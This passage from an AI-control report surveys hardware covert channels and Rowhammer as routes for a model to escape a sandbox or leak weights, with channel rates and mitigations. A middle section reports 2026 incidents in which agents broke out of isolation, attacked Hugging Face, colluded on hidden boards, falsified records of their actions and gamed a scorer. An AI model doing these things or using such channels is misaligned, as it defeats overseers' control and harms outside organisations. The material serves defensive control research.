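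Designers can remove the signal by refreshing memory on a fixed schedule, regardless of what programs do. In Bostancı and colleagues' simulations, this slowed the computer by an average of 7% with the memory they expect in the near future, and by much more with memory whose bits flip more easily. Another method, which slows the computer less, adds randomness to the timing and cuts the channel's capacity by 86%. If the PRAC channel's capacity fell by that much, it would still carry about 5 kilobits per second, roughly the rate that MIRI considers tolerable for a data centre.

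An AI company should probably accept the timing channel if it is a side effect of a working Rowhammer defence. Two programs that share memory can usually already signal through caches or competing memory traffic, so one more channel makes little difference. Without the defence, one of the programs might use Rowhammer to take over the whole machine.

### The memory in AI servers

The large GPUs that AI companies use to run their models have high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. The evidence about Rowhammer on HBM is incomplete.

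Olgun and colleagues tested six chips of an older generation, HBM2, and found flips in every row they tested. The weakest row flipped after 14,531 openings, which took 1.3 milliseconds, far less than the usual 32 milliseconds between refreshes. But the researchers used test boards that gave them direct control of the memory. They also turned off error correction and refreshing, and turning off refreshing disabled the memory's built-in defence. In a separate experiment, they found a way past that defence on one chip. The worst row had 247 flips among its 8,192 bits, which they thought was probably enough for a practical attack, but they did not carry one out.

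Nobody has shown the same thing on a working GPU. Lin and colleagues found no flips on an NVIDIA A30, which has HBM2, or on several newer cards with other types of memory. The Next Web reports that NVIDIA found none on cards with HBM2e, the next version. Lin and colleagues argue that an attacker could still gain privileges on the A100, a widely used AI GPU with HBM, because its error correction would miss some triple-bit errors. They infer this from the type of error correction, and an attacker would first have to produce the errors.

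There appears to be no published Rowhammer test of HBM3 or HBM3e, the versions in many current AI servers. Both support an extra layer of error correction inside the memory. That may help, but this kind of correction did not stop the Phoenix attack on DDR5, according to ETH Zürich researchers in The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025). So it is unknown whether a program running on a current AI server could flip bits in its high-bandwidth memory, or use those flips to gain privileges.

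The lack of a successful attack is weak evidence that none is possible. In little more than a year, researchers raised the flip rate on the A6000 about 7,000-fold. But HBM has its own defences, and success on GDDR6 does not show that attackers can overcome them.

A model's code may not need to attack HBM. Sandboxes for AI agents often run on ordinary processors, whose main memory may be DDR5. Phoenix succeeded against DDR5 on a desktop, but servers normally add their own error correction, so its success doesn't show that servers are vulnerable. Still, DDR5 is the type of memory that a sandboxed program is most likely to share with the software that confines it.

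### A fault that can supply what a channel lacks

In a few borderline cases, flips do convey information, though as side channels rather than covert channels. *An Experimental Analysis of RowHammer in HBM2 DRAM Chips* (2023) cites one work that uses Rowhammer to spy on a computer's temperature and another that uses it to observe power consumption. Lin and colleagues noticed that some flips depend on the data in nearby rows and suggest that this might let an attacker infer that data, but they leave the idea to future work.

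Rowhammer is dangerous for AI control mainly because it could remove the obstacles that make covert channels hard to use. A program that uses it to gain root can read secrets that the sandbox was hiding. It can also turn another program on the machine into a receiver, or use the machine's own network connection instead of a covert channel. A bandwidth limit would then hold only if a separate device enforced it, because the program could turn off any limit that the compromised machine enforces on itself.

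Bits per second is a poor measure of this danger because a single flip in the right place may be enough. Designers should therefore group Rowhammer with software flaws when they consider how a model might escape its sandbox, and list the timing delays caused by Rowhammer defences as a covert channel. A company that leaves hardware covert channels out of its control evaluations still has to consider Rowhammer because, like a hypervisor bug, it could allow a sandbox escape.

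## How much can leave a machine that has no network connection

In 1985, the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck showed that an ordinary television receiver, with a little extra equipment, could display what was on a computer screen some distance away. Governments had known about such leaks for decades and kept most of their work on them secret under the name TEMPEST. According to the National Security Agency's declassified history, the US military learned of the problem during the Second World War, when a researcher at Bell Labs noticed that an encryption machine caused spikes on an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory. Both leaks were side channels, since nobody was trying to send anything. *PowerHammer* (Guri, Zadov and colleagues, 2018) traces the covert use of these emissions to 1998, when researchers showed that a program could control what a display cable radiates. A later demonstration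 program used a monitor to play Beethoven on a nearby radio.

Researchers have since built covert channels out of most parts of an ordinary computer, at rates from 1 bit per hour to 300,000 bits per second.

### Why a program's activity shows up outside the case

A computer uses more electricity when it works harder. The changing current produces magnetic fields and radio waves and disturbs the power line, and the energy ends up as heat. Fans speed up to remove the heat, and indicator lights blink as data moves. A program affects all of these by doing more or less work, so it rarely needs special permission. The sending program in *PowerHammer*, for example, had only ordinary user rights.

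Putting the program in a virtual machine doesn't reliably stop it from sending data. In *RAMBO*, Guri (2024) found that fewer than 1% of bits arrived wrong when the sending program ran in a virtual machine. In *COVID-bit*, Guri (2022) found that a virtual machine weakened the signal by 2 to 8 decibels, a loss of roughly 40% to 85% of its power, which could shorten the channel's range without closing it.

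How much data gets out depends on the physical medium.

Radio channels can be the fastest because memory and data cables work at high frequencies, so the signal can use a wide range of frequencies. The waves pass through most walls, but metal blocks them. Data rates fall with distance because the signal fades towards the background noise. In the RAMBO tests, the signal was about 6,300 times as strong as the noise at half a metre and about six times as strong at 7 metres.

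Slowly changing magnetic fields pass through metal, including a Faraday cage, but their low frequency limits how much data they can carry. They also weaken with roughly the cube of the distance, so a receiver twice as far away gets about an eighth of the field. For the magnetic channel in *ODINI*, the Shannon–Hartley formula gives a maximum of about 300 bits per second close to a desktop or server and about 30 at the far end of the range, but the researchers achieved much lower rates.

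**Power lines.** A signal in a building's wiring fades slowly, losing about nine-tenths of its power per kilometre. The main limit is noise from other devices on the same circuit. Guri and colleagues received 1,000 bits per second from a desktop by clamping a sensor around its power cable. They received only 10 bits per second at the main electrical panel, where the signal mixed with noise from lights, a television and other computers.

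**Sound.** Fans and hard disks transmit data slowly. *BitJabber*, by Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos, lists earlier channels that carried 0.25 bits per second with cooling fans and 3 with a hard disk. Speakers are faster. Guri and colleagues cite two laptops that used inaudible sound to communicate at up to 20 bits per second, over distances of up to 19 metres. However, many secure sites have no computers with both speakers and microphones. Air can carry far more data, and MIRI cites purpose-built ultrasonic transmitters that reached 800 kilobits per second at 0.7 metres. But a model that can only run software has to use the computer's own parts, which limit the rate.

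**Light.** An indicator light can blink much faster than a fan can change speed. A hard-drive light carried 4,000 bits per second, which Zhan and colleagues give as the record before their own work. *xLED* (2017) sent data through the lights on network routers. The receiver needs a view of the light, so a solid wall or a closed cabinet blocks it.

**Heat.** Computers warm up and cool down slowly, and their temperature sensors typically read only in whole degrees. *BitWhisper* (Guri, 2015) sent 1 to 8 bits per hour between two desktops up to 40 centimetres apart. Even at the higher rate, a 256-bit key would take 32 hours. The channel works in both directions and, unusually, needs no extra equipment, because each computer detects the other's heat with its built-in sensors.

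### Published rates and distances

The table gives raw rates, without allowing for bits that arrive wrong.

| Channel | Medium | Rate and distance | Receiver | Sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitJabber (2020) | Radio | 300 kb/s at close range; 100 kb/s through 15 cm of concrete | Software-defined radio, directional antenna | Two desktops |
| RAMBO (2024) | Radio | 1,000 bit/s at 3 m; 100 bit/s at 7 m | Software-defined radio, simple antenna | Three desktops |
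| COVID-bit (2022) | Radio | Up to 1,000 bit/s, distance not stated; signal reached 2 m | Phone or laptop with a $1 antenna | Desktops, a laptop and a small single-board computer |
| MagWhisper (2026) | Magnetic | 133 bit/s at 10 cm; 72 bit/s out of a Faraday cage | $3 magnetic sensor, small computer | One desktop, three graphics cards |
| MagWhisper (2026) | Radio | 133 bit/s at 14 m | Software-defined radio, directional antenna | Same desktop |
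| ODINI (2018) | Magnetic | 40 bit/s at 5 cm; 1 bit/s at 1 m | Laboratory-grade magnetic sensor | Desktop, small PC and server |
| PowerHammer (2018) | Power line | 1,000 bit/s at the computer's cable; 10 bit/s at the main panel | Clamp-on current sensor, laptop | Desktop |
| BitWhisper (2015) | Heat | 1 to 8 bits per hour, up to 40 cm | Another desktop's temperature sensors | Desktop |

A software-defined radio is a general-purpose receiver that leaves most of the signal processing to a computer.

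The speed and distance in the COVID-bit row were measured separately, so the row doesn't show that the channel can carry 1,000 bits per second at 2 metres. Guri measured error rates at 1,000 bits per second without saying how far away the receiver was, and found a usable signal at 2 metres in a separate measurement. The distance also depended on the computer. The signal from one of the three desktops barely stood out from the noise at 60 centimetres.

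The Faraday cage test in *ODINI* was more limited than the paper's title suggests. With a desktop inside the cage, the researchers detected, from a metre away, a signal slightly above the noise, but they gave no data rate for this setup.

*Turning GPU into an FM Radio*, by Xiao, Feng and Han, describes a channel called MagWhisper that sent data out of a Faraday cage through the magnetic field around a graphics card. The researchers hid the sensor in a nearby drawer. At 72 bits per second, about 0.9% of the bits arrived wrong. With error correction, which lowered the useful rate to 41 bits per second, a 256-byte private key arrived intact. Sending the key at that rate takes about 50 seconds. The magnetic signal had a short range, with 5.5% of bits wrong at 35 centimetres. The card also gave off radio waves, and without a cage the researchers received these 14 metres away with fewer than 0.7%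 of bits wrong.

This is a large improvement on *ODINI*, published eight years earlier, which sent 10 bits per second over 20 centimetres. That improvement is a reason to treat the rates in the table as results achieved so far, not as physical limits.

BitJabber is by far the fastest channel in the table. Zhan and colleagues tested it in a typical office on two Dell desktops with DDR3, an older type of memory. They reached 300 kilobits per second with fewer than 1% of bits wrong after putting the antenna where the signal was strongest. They then moved the receiver into the next room, with the computer half a metre from the shared concrete wall, and received 100 kilobits per second with fewer than 0.5% of bits wrong. The signal was usable up to about 3 metres from a computer in a metal case, or more than 8 metres if tempered glass replaced one of the metal panels.

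The other channels in the table all run at 1,000 bits per second or less, within the few kilobits per second that MIRI would tolerate. BitJabber is many times faster than that limit. RAMBO also used radio emissions from memory, four years later and on newer computers, but it was a hundred times slower than BitJabber's through-wall rate. When Guri ran RAMBO at 5,000 bits per second or more, usually more than 5% of the bits were wrong. These results show that BitJabber's speed is not typical of radio channels, but they don't show that newer memory leaks less, because the two teams used different methods and receivers.

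Zhan and colleagues also rebuilt GSMem, an earlier radio channel whose inventors had reported 1,000 bits per second with only 0.087% of bits wrong. With a cheaper receiver in their own office, they measured 4.7% of bits wrong at close range and 38% through the wall. The formula for channels with errors gives a capacity of about 990 bits per second for the original test, 730 for the close-range repeat and 40 through the wall. With the second desktop, only 5.5% of bits were wrong through a wall, for a capacity of about 690. Capacity through a wall therefore differed by a factor of more than 15 between two office computers from the same manufacturer. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the second computer gave off stronger emissions, had a case that blocked less of the signal and transmitted where there was less radio interference.

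### From one desktop to a data centre

None of the trials in the table took place in a data centre. Most used a single desktop in an office or laboratory, with a receiver the researchers had positioned. Yu, Fu and colleagues, who also study radio emissions from computer memory, write that most earlier studies make the attack "less convincing" by relying on ideal electromagnetic conditions and fixed layouts.

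The graphics card trial by Xiao and colleagues comes closest to testing AI hardware, but it used consumer cards one at a time in a desktop. AI companies use cards and servers with different power supplies, cooling and cases, and any of these differences could change the signal.

Two of the papers tested a server, and both used the same IBM model. Over the power line, it was a much worse transmitter than the desktop, which sent 1,000 bits per second without errors. Guri and colleagues received 100 bits per second from the server without errors, but 4.8% of bits were wrong at 333 bits per second and 26% at 500. These error rates imply that capacity fell from about 240 bits per second when sending at 333 to about 87 when sending at 500.

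In the *ODINI* tests, the server was a slightly better magnetic transmitter than the desktop. At 1 bit per second and a distance of 1 metre, all the server's bits arrived correctly, while a tenth of the desktop's were wrong. The server had more processor cores and could produce a stronger field. One model of server is very little evidence, but it is enough to rule out that servers always leak less than desktops or always leak more.

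A server in use would also be busy with other work. In the PowerHammer tests, playing a video or making a backup weakened the signal, and heavy calculation greatly increased the share of wrong bits. In the COVID-bit tests, heavy calculation on a powerful desktop made no measurable difference to the signal, apparently because the machine had spare processor cores. Guri warns in *RAMBO* that a very heavy load on the host, or memory activity in another virtual machine, might interrupt the transmission. The tested workloads were all much lighter than training or running a large AI model. That heavier load could mask the signal, but a model that controls the machine's workload might be able to transmit when the load is light.

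Neighbouring machines would add more noise. The data rate over the power line was 100 times lower at the main panel than at the computer's own cable, in a laboratory with several PCs and some other equipment. A data centre may have thousands of servers, many of them identical, so their emissions would overlap. But an AI server uses much more power than a desktop, and larger currents can produce stronger signals. The desktop trials don't show which effect would be greater.

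In these papers, researchers usually assume that an attacker has already put malicious software on the isolated computer. This is difficult for a human spy but easier for a scheming model that the company already allows to run code there.

Many of the fastest figures for data centres assume purpose-built hardware, which the model would still lack. MIRI estimates that a hidden modem could send at least several megabits per second over a power line, while the fastest software-only rate it cites is 1 kilobit per second, from *PowerHammer*. MIRI also cites a device that sent more than 17 megabits per second through steel as vibrations.

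In the table, only the heat channel used an ordinary neighbouring computer as its receiver. Servers in a rack are close enough together for the channel in *BitWhisper*, but their cooling moves far more air than an office computer's, so the channel might not work there. If it did, an instance on one server could send a 10-bit signal to an instance on another in 75 minutes at the highest published rate. That might be enough to coordinate an action later that day, but the channel would be far too slow to move the weights.

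### Speed and the need for a receiver

BitJabber weakens the claim that emanation channels are always too slow to steal a model's weights. Sending the 70 gigabytes in the earlier example would take about two months at its through-wall rate and about three weeks at its top rate. Even if the channel worked equally well on an AI server, somebody would have to keep a receiver within a few metres throughout, and the model would have to keep transmitting without anyone noticing or interrupting it.

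Zhan and colleagues wanted speed for a different reason. An attacker may be able to stay near the target only briefly, and lingering to use a slow channel risks attracting suspicion. In ten minutes at 100 kilobits per second, a receiver would collect 7.5 megabytes, enough for more than 200,000 cryptographic keys but only about a ten-thousandth of the weights. A fast channel is therefore most useful to a visitor who wants documents or source code, which are too large for the slower channels but much smaller than a model.

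A channel slower than BitJabber is enough to leak a cryptographic key. RAMBO achieved 100 bits per second over 7 metres, and at that rate a 256-bit key takes less than three seconds to send. If a model can read such a key, the key's secrecy depends on keeping receivers away or blocking the signal.

Every trial assumed that a receiver was already in place. The most plausible receiver is probably the insider's phone in *COVID-bit*, but its owner would have to attach an antenna, install suitable software and know that a transmission was coming. Most of these channels also work in only one direction, so the receiver can't get missing data resent.

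A model acting without outside help therefore has no obvious way to use the radio, magnetic or power-line channels, however fast they become. The site determines how easily an outsider could place a receiver for it. A company with its own guarded building can keep strangers' equipment well away from its servers, but one that rents space in a shared data centre may have another customer's machines only a few metres away.

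## What AI agents have been shown to do

People designed all the channels described so far, chose the hardware, and wrote the programs at both ends. Whether an AI model could do the same is a separate question from whether it would. A model might use a hardware channel because someone asked it to. It might also try one unprompted, perhaps only to finish a task or, if it were scheming, to escape oversight. There is strong evidence that models use these channels when asked, but little evidence that they use them to escape oversight.

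### Ability on request

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that agents asked to probe the company's isolation had exchanged test data through shared hardware.

This is direct evidence that models can carry out such attacks, and it is stronger than the argument that they could learn them from published research. Designers can no longer justify leaving hardware out of their evaluations by saying that current models can't use these channels.

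They can say that the test was unlike an ordinary deployment. OpenAI used its strongest models and a lot of computing power. The agents were following instructions, so they had no reason to hide their work or fit it around another task. The data passed between isolated tasks, which is coordination rather than exfiltration. The same exercise also revealed escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet, so the agents still had software routes available.

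### The Hugging Face incident

Three months earlier, without being asked to, OpenAI's agents had broken out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Its technical report described the agents' actions as unintended and as a by-product of trying to solve the tests.

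In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, sent more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI control.

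The agents left messages for each other in an internal service that supplied them with software packages, and they reached the internet by exploiting a flaw in that service. Under Kemmerer's broad definition, the messages formed a covert storage channel, because every agent could read and alter a shared resource that nobody had intended for communication. The channel worked through software and did not depend on caches, memory faults or radio.

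The board also shows that instances of a model can find each other without a prior arrangement, at least through a medium like this one. In May, during training, an agent that lacked a file left a written request where another agent might see it. Other agents came across such notes and began to leave their own. The notes were in plain words and stayed in place until somebody read them, whereas a hardware signal usually vanishes at once, so the receiver has to be measuring at the right moment and know how to interpret what it detects. The incident is therefore good evidence that instances will cooperate once they meet, but much weaker evidence that they would meet through hardware.

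Training may have encouraged all this. The unreleased model's training overlapped with the period when the first message board existed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that some agents received positive rewards in training after using unintended methods. The July agents may have been repeating behavior that training had rewarded, in which case a model that had never received such rewards might behave differently.

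### What the agents did when a route closed

OpenAI had already tried to stop the misuse of the package service. It took the compromised version offline on July 5 and restricted what agents could do with the service on July 5 and 6. Tests resumed on July 7, and by July 8 agents had found another way to leave messages in the service.

The following night, an agent that had broken out of its sandbox tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked it, but it then got around them through the package service. In both cases the agents moved very quickly from one software route to another, as the easiest-route argument predicts. If OpenAI had removed the service altogether, the agents would have had more reason to look at the hardware, and the October test suggests that some of them could have used it.

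OpenAI did not connect its agents with the Hugging Face attack until July 20, a week after the attack ended. A monitoring tool had raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue. The agents had been writing tens of thousands of messages on one of the company's own servers. Two programs signalling through shared hardware would probably leave much less for an investigator to read.

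### Cheating and scheming

Many of the agents had impossible tasks, which OpenAI had not intended. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among the hardest 22%. Within hours of meeting, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks. They wrongly believed that the automated scorer would check how they had obtained those answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

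At least a fifth of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied expressed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained successful falsification, all of it small in scale. Whenever the agents explained why, their aim was to fool the scorer rather than the people running the test.

The incident was therefore a case of cheating on a test, with no sign of a long-term plan against OpenAI. The investigators inferred the motive largely from the agents' written reasoning. That reasoning may be incomplete, but the agents made little effort to disguise it.

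An agent's motive matters less to a control protocol than one might expect, because a falsified record misleads a human reviewer whether the agent is scheming or only trying to pass a test. An agent that only wants to pass an impossible test also has a motive to use any channel that might help, including a hardware one. Designers who plan only for scheming models could overlook this.

Wijk and colleagues also describe agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Some did so after agents acting as recruiters pressured them heavily. This is a serious finding for any protocol in which one instance of a model checks another's work.

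### Other escapes in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a security exercise in a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so it did not need a hidden channel.

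Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. Anthropic's testing partner had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, then connected them to the internet by mistake. OpenAI has also reported cases of its models reaching the internet during outside security tests.

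Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for more incidents. An automated scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found nothing else as severe. This is reassuring about network break-ins, but the scan could have missed two instances signalling through a shared processor, because that would not necessarily leave signs of internet access.

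All of these cases fit the view that models take the easiest route out. They can't show what a model would do without a network connection or exploitable software, because every model had at least one of these.

### Behaviour in tests and in real use

Even rare misbehaviour can matter to a company that runs many agents. Suppose, with an invented figure, that each run had an independent 1% chance of leaving its sandbox. Over 100 runs, the chance of at least one case would be

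1 − (1 − 0.01)^100 ≈ 0.63

or about 63%. One case may be enough, since a single agent started the main message board in the Hugging Face incident and hundreds of others followed.

Developers can try to measure the real rate in tests, but a model that suspects a test may behave differently. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of its behavioural audits of Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those of Opus 5.5, the model's internal state linked the suspicion of a test to a choice it made. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic offers almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the suspicion changes behaviour. Monitoring real use avoids some of this problem. In September, Anthropic reported that it had found no long-term evasion of oversight in its monitoring, although an outside tester had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit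 a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside the sandbox.

### Low risk because of limited ability

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access that Anthropic has since described for independent evaluators.

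Part of Anthropic's argument relies on its models' limited abilities, so that part has to be made again for each stronger model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its case by claiming that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, a term that refers to hidden behaviour in general rather than covert channels in particular. The report's listed limitations include that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes and that relevant abilities may change suddenly as models grow.

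Models have become more capable since July. METR (2026) found that Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, was "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", meaning tasks where a model can check whether it has succeeded. Getting a covert channel to work inside one computer is probably such a task if the model controls both ends. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated research was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for that risk.

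Anthropic also rated the misalignment risk from Mythos 5.2 as low, and the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. They may well be right, but evidence that behaviour was improving along with ability, even when the model didn't suspect a test, would be a better reason for confidence than limited ability.

### Research skill

The Hugging Face incident also indirectly suggests what a model might add to the published attacks. OpenAI reports that its agents twice exploited previously unknown flaws in the package service, which was an outside developer's product. OpenAI had not intended them to attack the service.

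A reasonable inference is that a model with this skill could also improve on the covert channels that people have built, and so exceed the published rates. The inference is loose because those flaws were in software, whereas a covert channel has to work on a particular machine with its own noise. The agents also shared their findings with one another, and some had reasoning budgets far larger than those in OpenAI's public products. A scheming model would have to do comparable work without anyone noticing the computing time it used.

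### Escaping oversight, and the weights

There appears to be no public case of a model using a hardware channel to escape oversight, or of any model's weights leaving a company through one. The October test comes closest to such an escape, but OpenAI had asked for it.

Everything agents are known to have taken left over the network, and most of it was far smaller than a set of weights. At Hugging Face, agents obtained production credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. Axios reports that in a related breach of OpenAI's own systems, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Secrets like these are small enough to send through most of the covert channels between programs on one machine. No agent is known to have tried to move weights through a hardware covert channel.

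## What it takes to close or slow the channels

An AI company can close some hardware channels by changing which programs run on which machines. Closing others would take a different operating system, a shielded room, or processors with features that today's servers lack.

### Separate machines

Running two programs on different computers removes the fastest channels between them, because they no longer share a cache, main memory or a GPU. It also prevents either program from using Rowhammer on the other's memory. The programs can still signal through anything the machines share, such as network equipment, storage or a power circuit.

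Running programs on separate machines leaves some capacity unused, and the amount depends on how many groups of programs have to be kept apart. Keeping sandboxed programs away from programs with internet access takes two pools of machines, which would leave little capacity unused, judging by Ristenpart and colleagues' estimate.

Giving every instance its own server costs much more. In the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another. If we assume, for illustration, that 50 sandboxes fit on one server, those agents would need 24 servers with sharing and 1,200 without it. A company that runs agents on this scale will want a safe way to share servers.

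### Partitioning caches and memory

An operating system can divide a shared cache by a technique called page colouring. It hands out memory in blocks called pages, and the physical address of a page determines which part of the cache can hold it. Pages that compete for the same part have the same "colour". If two programs only ever receive pages of different colours, neither can push the other's data out of the cache. The number of colours is

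S / (w × P)

where S is the size of the cache, w is the number of places in the cache that could hold any given piece of data, and P is the size of a page.

*Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) tested colouring on an Intel Core i7 and an older Arm chip. The Intel chip's second-level cache holds 256 kilobytes and w is 8, so with 4-kilobyte pages it has 256 / (8 × 4) = 8 colours. When a program could use only half the colours, most benchmarks ran less than 2% slower on the Intel chip and less than 1% slower on the Arm. The worst slowdown on the Arm was 6.5%, which fell to 2.5% when the program had three-quarters of the cache. Colouring also stops programs from sharing one copy of a file in memory, so the machine may need more memory.

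Colouring cannot divide the small first-level caches inside each core, because they have only one colour. It also cannot divide the connection to main memory, where a sender can signal by using more or less of the available bandwidth. Intel offers a way to limit each core's share of bandwidth, but Ge and colleagues consider the limits too approximate to stop a covert channel. Separate memory controllers nearly eliminated one channel between GPUs, though how much they reduce performance is unknown.

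The operating system's kernel, the part that every program relies on, can carry messages too. Ge and colleagues gave two programs different colours and ran them in turn on one processor core. The sender requested different services from the kernel, and the receiver detected which parts of the cache the kernel had used. The channel carried 395 bits per second.

### Time protection

Ge and colleagues argue that operating systems should prevent leaks through timing by default, as they already stop one program from reading another's memory. They call this time protection and added it to seL4, a small kernel with machine-checked proofs that it enforces its access rules.

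Each group of programs gets its own cache colours and its own copy of the kernel. When the processor switches between groups, the kernel clears the caches and other records inside the core, then waits until a fixed time has passed. The wait is necessary because clearing a cache takes longer if the last program changed more of its data. Before the researchers added the wait, a sender on the Arm chip could use this difference in clearing time to convey about 1.4 bits per signal.

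The table shows how much information each signal conveyed on the Intel chip, in thousandths of a bit. The last column gives the highest reading that noise alone could plausibly produce.

| Shared part | Unprotected | With time protection | Noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-level data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| First-level instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cache of memory addresses | 2,300 | 16.8 | 23.9 |
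| Second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |

The second-level cache still leaked. Ge and colleagues attribute this to the prefetcher, a circuit that loads data before a program requests it, and turning it off cut the leak to 6.4 thousandths of a bit. If the sender could signal every two milliseconds, as in the kernel test, the leak with the prefetcher on would be about 25 bits per second, which would send a 256-bit key in about ten seconds.

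Separate kernels reduced the kernel channel to 0.0006 bits per signal, which the researchers call closed or negligible. By the same arithmetic, that is about 0.3 bits per second, enough to leak the key in about 14 minutes. Time protection therefore slows these channels greatly, but a company should still keep keys out of a sandbox that shares a core.

Time protection had little measured overhead. Ge and colleagues ran benchmarks that alternated every 10 milliseconds with a program that kept attacking the cache. With full time protection, the benchmarks ran between 5.5% slower and 5.8% faster. Some sped up because the attacker could no longer disturb their part of the cache.

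However, these figures leave out what may be the largest loss of performance. To keep two programs from signalling over the memory connection, Ge and colleagues assume that only one group of programs runs on the whole machine at a time. With 50 sandboxes on a server, each would have the server to itself for a fiftieth of the time, and any cores it couldn't use would sit idle. For clouds, where many customers' programs run at once, they aimed only to stop side channels. They considered covert channels there "impossible to prevent", since the virtual machines can communicate with the outside world anyway.

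Better hardware would help with the leaks inside a core. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Heiser, 2023) reports that processors lacked the mechanisms an operating system needs to remove these channels completely. *fence.t.s* (Wistoff, Heiser and Benini, 2024) presents such a mechanism for a core that uses RISC-V, an open instruction set, and reports a measured slowdown of 1.0%. But few data-centre servers use RISC-V. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that develops seL4, says on its project page *Time Protection* that it is still extending seL4's proofs to timing channels and that a partner is still verifying the hardware.

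### One-way links

A data diode is a link whose hardware carries data in only one direction. If the diode points into a sandbox, the company can deliver code and data, but nothing in the sandbox can send data back over the same link. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) recommended diodes for the opposite direction, to carry monitoring logs out to a separate isolated network where an intruder on the monitored system could not edit them.

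Software that passes messages one way is harder to trust than a physical diode, because the sender may be able to tell from timing when the receiver has acted. Trustworthy Systems has been evaluating designs for seL4 that would remove timing channels from receiver to sender. A diode avoids this problem on its own link, but also removes the acknowledgements that ordinary network software relies on to resend lost data.

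A data diode into the sandbox doesn't secure the path out, and results must leave the sandbox for the model to be useful. The path out therefore needs its own inspection and bandwidth limit.

### Shielding and power filters

The cheapest steps against emanations control what is near the machines. RAND recommends that machines holding weights not share a room with untrusted devices or stand near a thin wall that borders an untrusted space. It also recommends banning phones and laptops near these machines and removing the machines' speakers, cameras and wireless parts. These rules make it harder to place a receiver, but they don't address the signal.

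MIRI's proposed enclosure would weaken the signal. It surrounds a group of eight racks with sheet metal, fills the inside with radio noise from a jammer, and uses antennas to listen for unexpected signals. The target is a leak of about a kilobit per second.

MIRI calculates that, at the frequency BitJabber used, a signal loses about 9 decibels for every 7 micrometres of steel. An enclosure with steel walls one millimetre thick would therefore block practically all of the signal, except what escapes through the openings for air, water and cables. Some existing enclosures built to a US National Security Agency (NSA) specification weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion, but AI racks need strong airflow and many cables and optical links. MIRI would route these through ducts with at least two right-angle bends, and rely on the jammer to cover any signal that still gets out.

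Power cables are more difficult. A filter has to let the mains current through, at about 60 hertz, and commercial filters typically pass frequencies up to several kilohertz as well. If a sender can use 10 kilohertz and its signal is as strong as the noise, the Shannon–Hartley formula gives

10,000 × log2(1 + 1) = 10,000 bits per second

for each cable. Eight racks have 64 such cables, for a total of 640 kilobits per second, which could carry 70 gigabytes in ten days. This is a theoretical limit, and the fastest software-only attack over a power line reached 1 kilobit per second. MIRI suggests adding noise to each cable and listening for any signal underneath it, and expects this to bring the limit down to tens of bits per second per cable.

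MIRI estimates that the materials would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight racks, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the $32 million it assumes the racks cost. The range is wide largely because manufacturers make most of these power filters by hand to order, so nobody knows what they would cost in volume. The estimate also leaves out guards and inspections. Inspecting ten racks for hidden transmitters would mean disassembling or destroying tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

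An AI company could probably skip the teardowns if it trusts its suppliers, since a scheming model cannot build a transmitter into a server. For a rushed deployment, MIRI would first address radio from ordinary components and signals in power lines, because these channels are fast even without hidden hardware. A company worried about its own model could address only those two.

The design is based on a three-week study and has no tested prototype. The enclosure was also meant to be used alongside other safeguards. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* combines air gaps and physical monitoring with memory wiping and with repeating calculations on other machines.

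### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) for protecting model weights, based on the attackers a system should withstand. An SL1 system should withstand amateurs, an SL3 system should withstand criminal groups and insiders, and an SL5 system should withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

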